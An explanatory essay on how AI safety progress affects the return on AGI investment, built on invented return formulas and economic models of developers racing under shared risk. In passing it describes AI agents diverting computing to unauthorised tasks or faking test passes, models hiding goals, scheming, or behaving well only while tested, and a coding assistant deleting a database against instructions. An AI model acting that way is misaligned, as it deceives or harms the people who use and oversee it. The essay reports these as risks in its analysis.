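# Whether AI safety progress would reduce the return on investment in AGI, and why some argue it cannot

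## What a return on AGI investment is and how safety work enters it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work people do for pay. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and investors put in very large sums because they expect the finished system to earn much more than it costs. The private return is what a developer and its investors expect to gain per unit of money spent, not counting harm to other people.

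Many of the same companies also work on AI safety. Safety progress means new methods or knowledge that make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, or that show how likely the harm is. People disagree about how a safety breakthrough would affect the private return on AGI. Some argue that it could only raise the return or leave it unchanged. Others expect certain safety results to slow developers down or make some projects not worth funding.

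### The short argument and a formula

An AGI would earn money through what it can do. Safety work leaves those abilities in place and either makes them cheaper to supply without accidents or attracts customers who would otherwise stay away. If a new safety method turns out to be a nuisance, the developer can choose not to use it and build as before. The method therefore only adds to the developer's options, so the best of them cannot be worse than it was before.

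Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that alignment, the work of getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, is largely "market-supplied safety", meaning that companies pay for it because it makes their systems more attractive as products. Optimists make the same claim about incentives, but Nielsen thinks this is bad news because better products bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

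A formula makes it easier to see what the argument assumes:

return = [w(1 − h)uV − (C + t)] / (C + t)

- V is the value of AGI to everyone who could use it, if every use were open and nothing went wrong.
- w is the share of that value the developer expects to capture.
- h is the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the developer's payoff.
- u is the share of possible uses, counted by value, that customers and governments allow.
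- C is the cost of building the system.
- t is the cost of the safety work.

The expected payoff is w(1 − h)uV, and the outlay is C + t. The table shows an invented case in which V = 1000, w = 0.3 and C = 80.

| Case | h | u | t | Expected payoff | Outlay | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.5 | 20 | 135 | 100 | 35% |
| Catastrophe half as likely | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 | 142.5 | 100 | 42.5% |
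| Safety work half as costly | 0.10 | 0.5 | 10 | 135 | 90 | 50% |
| More uses allowed | 0.10 | 0.6 | 20 | 162 | 100 | 62% |
| All three changes | 0.05 | 0.6 | 10 | 171 | 90 | 90% |

Every change raises the return, as the short argument predicts. Halving the chance of catastrophe, h, raises it least, because the developer's chance of keeping its payoff only goes from 90% to 95%. Safety progress matters most to investors who already believe the danger is great. If h starts at 0.6 and the other values stay as in the first row, the project loses 40% of the money invested, but halving h to 0.3 turns that loss into a 5% gain.

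The largest single gain in the table comes from u, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay *Want to win the AGI race?* argues that this term deserves the most attention. Aschenbrenner expects public alarm to grow until the ability to align an AGI becomes the binding constraint on deploying it, and asks whether society would let a company deploy a system with, for example, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. If the catastrophe in the invented case were that grave and the public believed in it, a u of 0.5 would seem too high. Aschenbrenner also wants a solution clear enough for a consensus to form around it. A method that works but is trusted by nobody outside the company would lower h but barely raise u.

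Safety work can also raise w by improving security. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jordan reasons that each step towards theft-proof models makes investment more appealing, because fewer outsiders can steal the product and compete with it. Jordan notes that, by this reasoning, nobody should invest much at present levels of security, since several governments could probably steal an AGI as soon as it was finished, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Perhaps investors expect such governments not to compete in their markets, or perhaps they have not accounted for the risk. Theft is only one limit on w. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that most of the surplus will go to hardware suppliers and the firms that use the models, rather than to the AI laboratories.

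The formula treats its terms as independent, although a system with more permitted uses also has more ways to go wrong. It also leaves out that a single developer controls h only partly, since a rival's system could cause the catastrophe. Neither omission reverses the results in the table, but both make the result for any single developer less certain than the formula implies.

### Four kinds of safety progress

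"Safety progress" covers at least four different things, which enter the formula in different places. The short argument has a single term for all of them.

Most people think of safety work as methods that make systems safer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's list, which includes training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring their use, restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and limiting what a model can do if it turns out to be misaligned. These methods lower h, may raise u, and can lower t where they replace something more expensive.

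Evidence of how dangerous a system is can change customers' and investors' estimate of h, but it does not by itself change the system. Shah and colleagues give the example of a dangerous-capability evaluation, a set of tasks that measures whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. A good safety score reassures customers and investors and a bad one alarms them, so their estimate can move in either direction.

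Tools that let outsiders check a system address the problem of trust. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) use the word assurance for any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, as distinct from safety and alignment themselves. One form of assurance is the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues write that a developer can argue that the model lacks the capability to do harm, or that its safeguards have withstood determined attacks by testers. Checks like these could raise u a good deal. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that investors will value firms by their ability to insure and warrant what their AI systems do. These tools also make it practical for a government to enforce limits.

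Safer substitutes for AGI are narrow systems that do some of the same valuable work. One existing example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and outperforms human experts in its field. If narrow systems could do most of what customers want, an AGI developer would have less to sell, regardless of any change in h.

The short argument is strongest for safety methods, because a developer can choose whether to use them, and one that works improves the developer's position. The return can fall when safety progress takes a form the developer cannot set aside, such as a published finding that its system is dangerous, an auditor's access, or a competitor's safer product. A method also stops being optional once a regulator requires it.

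Anwar and colleagues define a system as aligned when it is trying to behave as its developer intends, and as safe when it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. Alignment in this sense can make a system more dangerous if its developer intends harm. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore raise the value of AGI to its owner without making anyone else safer.

### The alignment tax

Most safety methods impose an alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no tax, while at the maximum tax an aligned system is useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. It also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax, which are getting developers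 and governments to accept it and doing research to reduce it.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the cost into three parts in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version of itself. One can measure it by the extra computing needed to recover that ability: if a developer must run the model twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. In the formula, this tax lowers V or adds to running costs that the formula leaves out. A development tax, which corresponds to t, consists of researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. By comparison, t starts at 25% of C in the invented case above.

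A time-to-deployment tax is a delay, which the formula does not include. Suppose, for illustration, that investors discount future income at 20% a year. A year's delay then cuts the starting return from 35% to 12.5%. A method that halved h but took a year to apply would give 18.75%, still below the original 35%, so a developer with a free choice would turn it down. Leike reported that the alignment steps took about nine months for GPT-3 and that OpenAI later cut this to three, but he warned that more capable models would need new techniques, which might undo that gain.

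The tax can also be negative. According to Leike, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects later measurements. In one study it includes, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, made models below about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable but improved models of 13 and 52 billion.

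Canale also estimates how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size, N, using the formula aN^α. If α is below 1, safety work takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to N. For making text classifiers resist attacks, α was 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times the computing. It was close to zero for correcting false answers in a family of open models, and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the data were inconclusive. These results mildly support the short argument, because they suggest that t need not use up the gains as C grows. They cover a few faults in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Canale makes no claim about the most capable systems.

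The size of the tax matters because a developer that accepts a large one can lose customers to a rival that does not, and then the method goes unused and has no effect on anyone's return. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) therefore presents its method, which adds artificially written text to the data a model first learns from, as easy to fit into existing training, with almost no loss of ability. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* proposes using slow and expensive safeguards only for tasks that could lead to catastrophe, fewer than 1% of the total, so that the average cost stays small. That would depend on recognising those tasks in advance.

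### Private and social return

An externality is a cost or benefit to people other than those who make the decision. The social return includes all externalities. It is calculated like the private return, but without w, because value counts no matter who receives it, and with hX subtracted, where X is the harm a catastrophe does to everyone other than the developer.

If X is 5000 in the starting case, also an invented figure, the developer still expects a return of 35%. Society expects 450 in value, 500 in harm and 100 in outlay, a return of minus 150%. Halving h raises the social return to plus 125%, an improvement worth 275, of which the developer receives 7.5. A developer that cared only about profit would therefore refuse to pay 8 for a safety result worth 275 to the world. If X is zero and h is at its original value, the social return is 350%, higher than the developer's, because others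 enjoy most of the value and bear no harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, citing AI-made intimate imagery, whose victims are usually not the company's customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that competition will lead companies to spend considerably on preventing many types of accident, but argues that frontier AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes.

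*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost when it gives bad advice or offends someone. The supplier invests in safety before bargaining over its fee and has to share the gain with its customers, so even for ordinary accidents it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Tsoy leaves catastrophes out of the model.

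Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models investment when AI can cause a catastrophe. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divert part of it to tasks the owners never authorised, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that hits everyone becomes more likely. Investors account for their own exposure to that loss but treat its probability as unaffected by their own investment, so they build too much. In an illustration with parameters chosen to show the mechanism, one more unit of capacity at the level investors choose costs 0.200 and is worth 0.141 to society, and welfare would be highest with about 14% less capacity. In a two-sector version, Pinter finds a case in which the market builds too little in one sector, because expanding it draws the other sector's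 agents back to useful work.

In Pinter's one-sector model, the private and social choices would coincide if owners could prevent diversion altogether. Complete alignment would therefore remove the reason for holding investment back, but partial progress would not necessarily do so.

### Return, amount invested and speed

A higher return, more investment and faster development often go together, and people slide from one to another. They can part.

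The return on an investment is the profit divided by the amount invested, so a developer may prefer a 20% return on 1000 to a 35% return on 100, since the profit is 200 instead of 35. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* examines a claim it associates with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the revenue from each model covers its own research and development costs, but the company loses money because the next model costs so much more. As a hypothetical example, if a model that cost 100 brings in 135 in the same year that the company spends 300 on its successor, the return on the finished model is 35%, but the company spends 165 more than it takes in that year.

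The return also affects how much people invest. In Pinter's model, investors keep adding capacity until the last unit just pays for itself. If safety progress makes AGI projects more profitable, investors put in more money and fund less promising projects too. The average return may then fall back towards its original level, so the return alone may not show that safety progress has enlarged the industry.

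A developer also decides how much to spend on reaching AGI first and how much on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide fixed resources between the two. Above a critical market size, these firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, so fast development does not prove that the return is high.

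Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose only how fast to develop, at no direct cost. Each firm weights its future profits by the probability that no disaster has ended them. Faster safety progress can make a firm both more valuable and willing to develop more slowly, because it has more to lose and a shorter wait for safety to catch up.

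## The case that safer AI is worth more to its developers

Several writers on AI safety argue that a model sells better if it does what its users want and does not embarrass or injure them. On this view, safety progress brings more investment into AGI. Some of these writers think this is the best argument for safety research to offer a company, while others see it as a reason to do less of that research.

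### Alignment as part of the product

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, compared practical alignment work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs went off at random, nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat. Nielsen applied similar reasoning to chatbots. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it posted racist messages. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, Nielsen thought, AI would have remained a minor news item. Alignment work made these systems more attractive to customers, easier for other companies to build on, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments.

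Comparing AI to a bomb overstates how much AI's value depends on control. A bomb that might explode at any moment is a liability to its owner, but people still buy a chatbot that is wrong one time in twenty. Better control makes an AI product incrementally more valuable, and evidence is needed to determine by how much.

By 2025 Nielsen had turned the comparison into an argument about which kinds of safety work get money. It concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task, and it runs roughly as follows:

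1. An ASI would be dangerous mainly because of the power it confers, for example the power to design a virus as infectious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. This is true whether or not the system obeys its owner.
2. A company can train its own model to refuse such requests, but other people can undo the training or build models without it. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.
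3. Alignment work makes AI more acceptable to customers and governments, so more money flows in and dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.
4. The market does not pay anyone to stop cheap means of mass destruction from spreading, so that part of safety falls behind.

In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen adds that AI companies spend more on alignment as they grow, so one more alignment researcher makes little difference, and recommends work on governance or on slowing development instead. Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher, had objected that if a single ASI will dominate the world, aligning it is the whole task. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only one part of making ASI safe, and a part that companies will fund anyway.

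Nielsen does not think companies will pay for every kind of safety, and complains in the same essay that markets reward developers more for making systems more autonomous than for making them safer. The claim about investment requires only that companies pay for whatever keeps a product acceptable to its buyers and to the governments that permit it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that alignment makes AI easier to deploy and sell, and welcomes this. In a 2023 essay, he called alignment the likely constraint on deploying AGI, and fear of extinction was only one of his reasons. He points out that a company could hardly use a future model across the whole economy if it could not reliably stop the model from breaking the law. Current methods depend on people judging what a model produces, and people cannot judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to follow. He expects governments to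 react clumsily, as they did to covid, and notes that an overly cautious reaction would make a convincing solution even more valuable.

Aschenbrenner adds that alignment would be very valuable commercially even if it were a big barrier in only half of possible futures. Suppose, in the invented case above, that in half of futures governments forbid every use of the system unless the developer can show that it is safe. Without a solution, the expected payoff falls from 135 to 67.5 against an outlay of 100, and the project loses about a third of its money. A convincing solution restores the 135, so the developer should be willing to pay up to 67.5 for it, even if the real chance of catastrophe stays the same. If governments would be that strict in only a tenth of futures, the solution is worth 13.5. The argument therefore depends heavily on how firmly governments act.

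Aschenbrenner also raises the possibility that companies would keep valuable alignment methods secret. Secrecy would help the inventor gain market share, but it would leave rivals' systems as dangerous as before, and a catastrophe caused by a rival could still destroy the inventor's payoff.

The research company AE Studio makes the commercial case for alignment to policymakers and investors who associate safety with paperwork and lost market share. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025) compares alignment to solar power, which people once dismissed as an expensive luxury and many now choose because it is cheap. Solar power cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. AE Studio expects buyers to choose aligned AI out of similar self-interest, and notes that virtually all major developers already use RLHF or a close relative of it because they could not compete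 otherwise.

It lists ten recent papers in which a technique with some connection to alignment also improved performance. In one, researchers trained a model to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating correct ones. With about 50,000 examples and an hour of training, it matched the mathematical reasoning of models that had needed 140 times more training. Another reports better results on hard mathematics after researchers gave a model feedback on each step of its reasoning as well as on the final answer. A third finds that averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF preserves most of the abilities that the training would otherwise remove.

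These examples show that alignment and capability research overlap, but they don't show that companies will fund whatever safety requires. A developer with no interest in safety would still have good reason to invent a better way to teach a model mathematics. AE Studio itself acknowledges that such methods are highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may have more ways around human oversight.

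AE Studio also wants the government to offer computing credits, grants and preferential contracts to companies that adopt good alignment methods. If alignment already paid for itself, companies would not need the subsidy. AE Studio answers that solar power also needed years of public support before it could compete. One commenter on the post doubted that officials could tell alignment research from capabilities research presented as alignment, and the list of ten papers makes that doubt hard to dismiss.

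Solar panels reduce emissions even when households buy them only because they are cheap. Alignment is different, because when a business buys a model for its ability to follow instructions well, the chance of a catastrophe may not change.

### When visible problems hold back a release

A developer may keep a finished system off the market because it has obvious faults. Fixing them lets the developer start selling, which has a large commercial effect. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) explains why this could be bad for everyone else.

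Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or commonly overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while they know of a serious unsolved problem, but they will release one with a problem they have not noticed.

Suppose a new system sometimes deletes customers' files and would also pursue its own ends if it had enough power. The company knows only about the first fault and delays the release until researchers have fixed it. It then releases the system with the second fault still in it, and researchers have had less time to find that fault. If the fix brings the release forward by a year, and investors still discount future income at 20% a year, the return in the invented case rises from 12.5% to 35%, but the chance of catastrophe does not fall.

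Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. Dai also argues that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait. Dai's examples of hidden problems, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, include the concentration of wealth and power after AGI and the risk that AI systems doing safety research will make philosophical errors. A company choosing an AI model for its accounts department is unlikely to consider either problem.

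The same difficulty can arise even when no problem is hidden, because the developer's return doesn't count harm to other people. The table uses the earlier invented case with u = 0.5 and an outlay of 100, and again assumes a catastrophe would cost other people 5000.

| Chance of catastrophe (h) | Developer's return | Does the developer build? | Expected net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −40% | No | 0 |
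| 0.30 | 5% | Yes | −1250 |
| 0.10 | 35% | Yes | −150 |
| 0.05 | 42.5% | Yes | 125 |

The developer builds the system once the danger, h, falls below about 33%, but society gains only when h is below about 7%. Cutting h from 60% to 30% therefore makes the system much safer but leaves society far worse off, because nobody would have built it at 60%. Society loses only if safety progress stops partway, since it gains once h falls below about 7%.

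Whether research is likely to stop partway depends on how failures appear. If faults grow gradually as systems become more capable, developers will see small versions first, and each improvement will reduce some real harm. But a system might behave well until it reaches a certain level of ability and then fail disastrously, perhaps because it can now tell when someone is testing it. Years of successful repairs would then mostly have given the developer unwarranted confidence in the system.

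This argument assumes that leaders hold back systems with known problems. A commenter on Dai's post called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic messages and called itself MechaHitler, and about a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth $200 million. One chatbot scandal is weak evidence of how leaders would treat an AGI that might kill people. But if they would release an AGI despite its visible faults, fixing those faults would not bring the release forward and would have much less commercial value.

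Dai also reconstructs a reply from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. Researchers may have to solve visible problems in current models first to gain the knowledge and skill to work on harder, less visible ones. If so, a fix that brings a release forward may still reduce the time researchers need to solve the harder problems. Dai would want to know how promising this route is, and whether people are overlooking still more obscure problems that would be safer to work on.

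### Theft and the developer's share

Safety work can also protect the developer's share of the value by making models harder to steal. Jordan reaches this view by considering two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit, and AGI would depend on donors who thought everybody should have it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate the rest, which would be a powerful reason to invest and to race. Jordan places the present somewhere in between, and thinks criminals or rival companies, as well as governments, might be able to steal a model.

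In the invented case, the developer keeps 30% of the value if its model stays secure. Suppose that a thief who sells the model would cut this share to 5%. The project then loses money on average if the chance of theft is above about 31%. This makes it puzzling that investors pay so much while security is weak.

If the governments that can steal a model do not compete for the developer's customers, theft costs the developer much less. If its share fell only from 30% to 25%, the project would return 12.5% even if theft were certain. A thief who did want to compete would need a lot of computing power to serve many customers, and the stolen model would lose value once the developer released a better one. Jordan finds it equally mysterious that some companies pay to develop open-source models, which outsiders can copy without stealing. Those companies presumably expect to earn money from something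 other than sole possession of the model.

If these explanations are right, better security still raises the return, but by much less than the argument from theft implies. Security would matter more for a system that could do most of a country's research, because a foreign government would have stronger reasons to use a stolen copy in direct competition. Jordan sets aside the danger that thieves would misuse a model. That danger makes the case for security stronger for society than for investors.

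### Looking safe and being safe

Customers, investors and officials act on how safe they believe an AI is, so a developer can also gain from safety work that reassures them without reducing the danger.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the large AI developers, argues that much of the safety work inside them helps their business. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that safety researchers cannot catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. It says the research does, however, help the company turn models into products. Looking serious about safety also helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and advertise to consumers, which Ellen calls safety-washing. Ellen also warns that managers under competitive pressure can move safety researchers to product work.

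Ellen had complained to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists jobs at AI companies. Its reply under the post, signed Benjamin, rejects the view that technical safety research at these companies is net harmful, and says that working there, even in other roles, can be the best career step for some readers. In a longer article cited in the reply, 80,000 Hours argues that a leading but careful AI project could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, and that much of the work that makes models more useful probably does not make them more dangerous. Ellen asked what evidence supported the second claim, and whether 80,000 Hours really regarded the existing companies as careful.

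Another commenter argued that if a worried researcher turned the job down, the company would hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety, and the safety-washing would continue almost as effectively. The company would also have one fewer employee telling colleagues that the technology could kill everyone.

Neither side measures how much safety research at these companies reduces danger and how much it merely reassures people. The difference matters less for the return on investment than for the public, because reassurance can increase the number of permitted uses whether or not it is justified, at least until an accident. Long-term investors should still care, because false reassurance does not reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the payoff.

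### Which safety work customers pay for

If safer systems are worth more, we would expect organisations to limit their use of AI because of faults that safety research could fix. The best evidence concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use other software to do so.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. It focuses on the 86 survey responses about systems in use or on trial. Most of the researchers work at universities, with a few at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and several technology companies gave gifts to the project. When asked about their top priority in development, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work. Another 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

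The teams manage unreliable agents by giving them little freedom. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team allows unrestricted exploration, and it confines the agent to a test environment with strict checks. Some agents can read a company's systems but not change them, and engineers act on their reports.

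These restrictions suggest that customers would get more value from models they could trust with longer tasks. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that even an expensive model costs very little to run compared with the experts whose work it supports. A developer whose model needed less checking could therefore charge much more and still save its customers money. But the restrictions are also a substitute for safety research. A customer who can get acceptable results by having an employee approve each change will pay extra for a better model only up to the value of the employee's time it would save.

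The survey covers only organisations that had already built an agent, so it cannot show what stopped the others. It also closed in October 2025, and some of the restrictions may have loosened with newer models. Security is a more prominent concern in later evidence on organisations that hesitate. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports on a survey that the Ponemon Institute published in March 2026. Only 38% of respondents said their organisation had fully or partly adopted agents, and 43% said it lacked proper controls for managing the risks. In an earlier survey by Harvard Business Review and the software vendor Workato, described in Fortune (2025), 31% named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge and 23% named output quality. Workato sells products to companies with such worries, so its figures deserve some caution.

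In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies, researchers and the public about the security of AI agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. People who answer such requests tend to have an interest in the subject, but these responses came from organisations with different aims. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative policy group, says businesses and government agencies are delaying adoption because the autonomy that makes agents useful also makes them hard to control. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that Amazon described a "security box" around agents, a set of constraints that would allow wider use.

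The Center for a New American Security warned in its response, *Agent Security RFI*, that without better ways to secure agents, adoption would either stall or proceed unchecked until a serious breach. Only the first outcome supports the view that customers pay for safety in advance. In the second, they buy unsafe systems and the developer loses nothing until something goes wrong.

Strong demand has also not produced rapid improvement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) breaks reliability down into consistency, robustness to small changes, the ability to predict one's own errors, and limits on the damage when something fails. It finds that reliability improved very little over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose. Its examples include a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions not to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*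 likewise finds that even leading agents are still unreliable enough to hamper deployment in many settings. Perhaps developers found accuracy easier to improve, or easier to advertise. Either way, they could still have made more money by improving reliability.

The claim that safer AI is worth more is easier to defend for reliability and security than for work on dangers that customers do not notice, such as finding out whether a model has hidden goals that it would pursue if it had the chance. Sceptics say that this work does not increase sales today, and that a company short of cash would cut it first because it would gain more from making its model faster, cheaper or more engaging. They say the same of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the calculations inside a model are doing.

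Defenders of the market answer that the largest revenues will come from agents that do office work for other businesses. Those customers need a model that keeps personal data private and does not fake success by writing code that only produces the answers a test expects. They do not need it to be engaging. A model that schemed against its users would also be unsuitable for this work. Improving alignment may also be cheaper than improving performance, because developers have already put so much work into performance.

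The reply is convincing for faults that a customer can discover. A business that finds faked test results can change supplier. But a model that hides its goals well looks, by definition, like one with no hidden goals, so the customer has no reason to pay more for the honest one. Pan and colleagues' survey of people building agents is consistent with this. Among respondents with deployed systems, 80% wanted higher productivity, which they could measure fairly easily, and only 12% wanted to reduce risk.

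Demand could still come from buyers who set requirements before an accident. A US government request for information (Federal Register, 2026) lists agents that pursue misaligned objectives as a security risk, alongside attacks by outsiders. If government contracts began to require tests for hidden goals, developers would have a commercial reason to fund the research behind those tests.

Developers have less reason to pay for general safety theory than for fixes to their own products, even where the theory would help them. A company that stops its chatbot from insulting customers keeps most of the benefit, but a result about how any advanced system might go wrong is useful to every competitor once published, so each company would rather someone else paid for it.

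## The case that developers race whatever the level of danger

Safety progress might also fail to reduce investment if developers would build AGI however dangerous it was, because making it less dangerous would then hardly change their decision. Several economic models come close to this conclusion. In all of them, a few developers compete for a large prize under a shared hazard, a risk of catastrophe that hits every developer, whoever causes it.

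This line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be very powerful, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also finds that information about rivals increases the danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later qualified the result about information, finding that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut more corners when they discover they are close.

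### A loss that falls on everyone

One might expect a large enough catastrophe to stop the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. The paper, which Tan first released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, models two rivals who can each deploy an AGI. Tan has the United States and China mainly in mind, but applies the reasoning to companies too. The rival that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. V and h again stand for the value of AGI and the chance of a catastrophe, and the model adds three terms:

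- D is the loss that a catastrophe inflicts on each rival.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower.

The two can then expect:

leader = (1 − h)(1 − S)V − hD − I

follower = (1 − h)SV − hD

The follower also loses D, because staying out of the race gives no protection against what the leader deploys. To see whether a rival would rather lead or follow, subtract the second line from the first:

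advantage of leading = (1 − h)(1 − 2S)V − I

The term hD was in both lines, so it has gone. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Each rival deploys once the advantage of leading is positive, which happens when V rises above

deployment threshold = I / [(1 − h)(1 − 2S)]

The size of the catastrophe does not appear in this formula. It does appear if we ask whether deployment is worth its risk, meaning whether the leader expects more than the zero it would get if nobody deployed. For that, V must exceed

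break-even threshold = (I + hD) / [(1 − h)(1 − S)]

When V lies between the two thresholds, the rivals deploy although each expects to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose that V = 300, I = 100, D = 1000, h = 0.2 and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects 240 − 200 − 100, a loss of 60, and the follower expects a loss of 200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each does 140 better by leading than by following. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the leader would expect to lose 260 and the follower 400, so the advantage of leading would still be 140.

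Similarly, a small investor can do better by investing in AGI than in bonds even when catastrophe is likely. In the starting case of the return formula, 100 invested in AGI brings in 150 unless there is a catastrophe. If h is 0.6, the expected return is minus 40%. A bond that turns 100 into 105 would also be worthless after human extinction, so its expected return is minus 58%. The AGI project pays more in every future without a catastrophe. This reasoning assumes that the catastrophe would destroy both investments and that the investor's own money does not affect its probability, as the investors in Pinter's model also assume. An investor large enough to decide whether the project goes ahead should reason differently.

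### What safety progress does to the two thresholds

The table continues the example with I = 100 and S = 0. Its last column gives the value at which deployment is worth the risk to both rivals combined, which Tan uses as the social benchmark. This benchmark counts D twice because both rivals bear it.

| Chance of catastrophe (h) | Loss to each rival (D) | Rivals deploy above | Worth the risk to the leader above | Worth the risk to both above |
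|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1000 | 125 | 375 | 625 |
| 20% | 2000 | 125 | 625 | 1125 |
| 10% | 1000 | 111 | 222 | 333 |
| 5% | 1000 | 105 | 158 | 211 |

Halving h from 20% to 10% lowers the deployment threshold by about a tenth, because a system that is more likely to work is more likely to deliver the prize. The break-even threshold falls by about two fifths. At V = 300, the rivals deploy in both cases, but the leader's expected loss of 60 becomes a gain of 70, so safety progress raises the return on AGI without changing anyone's decision.

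Because of the cancellation effect, the rivals' decision depends on the probability of catastrophe but not on its size. If they learned that h was really 50%, the deployment threshold would rise from 125 to 200, but they would still deploy at V = 300. In this example they stop deploying only when h passes 67%, although the leader loses on average once h is above about 15%, and the two together lose once it is above about 9%. In the model, danger can therefore deter developers, but only at levels far above the point where stopping would be in their interest.

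This affects Tan's prediction about "warning shots", limited disasters that reveal how dangerous AI has become. Tan expects them to change the race little, because they raise the rivals' estimate of D, which cancels out. But a warning shot could also raise their estimate of h, and the effect of that depends on how far V already exceeds the deployment threshold.

Tan includes safety research by making h fall with the time before deployment, τ:

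h = e^(−λτ)

Here λ is the rate at which safety knowledge grows. If λ is 0.2 a year, reaching h = 20% takes about eight years, and doubling λ halves that. In the basic model, both rivals have the same λ and neither can change it, so neither decides whether to pay for safety research. Tan mentions such research in a footnote as another way to respond to a larger D. The thresholds are values of V, not dates, so we can't use the model to estimate how many months sooner a safety breakthrough would bring deployment.

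The result changes if one rival thinks its own system is safer. D then no longer cancels, and with S = 0 the threshold becomes

[I − D(h of the rival − h of one's own system)] / (1 − h of one's own system)

If a developer puts the risk from its own system at 15% and from its rival's at 20%, its threshold falls from 125 to 59, and a larger D lowers it further. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium" and finds it in Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence safety standards, and in Elon Musk's reasons for founding xAI.

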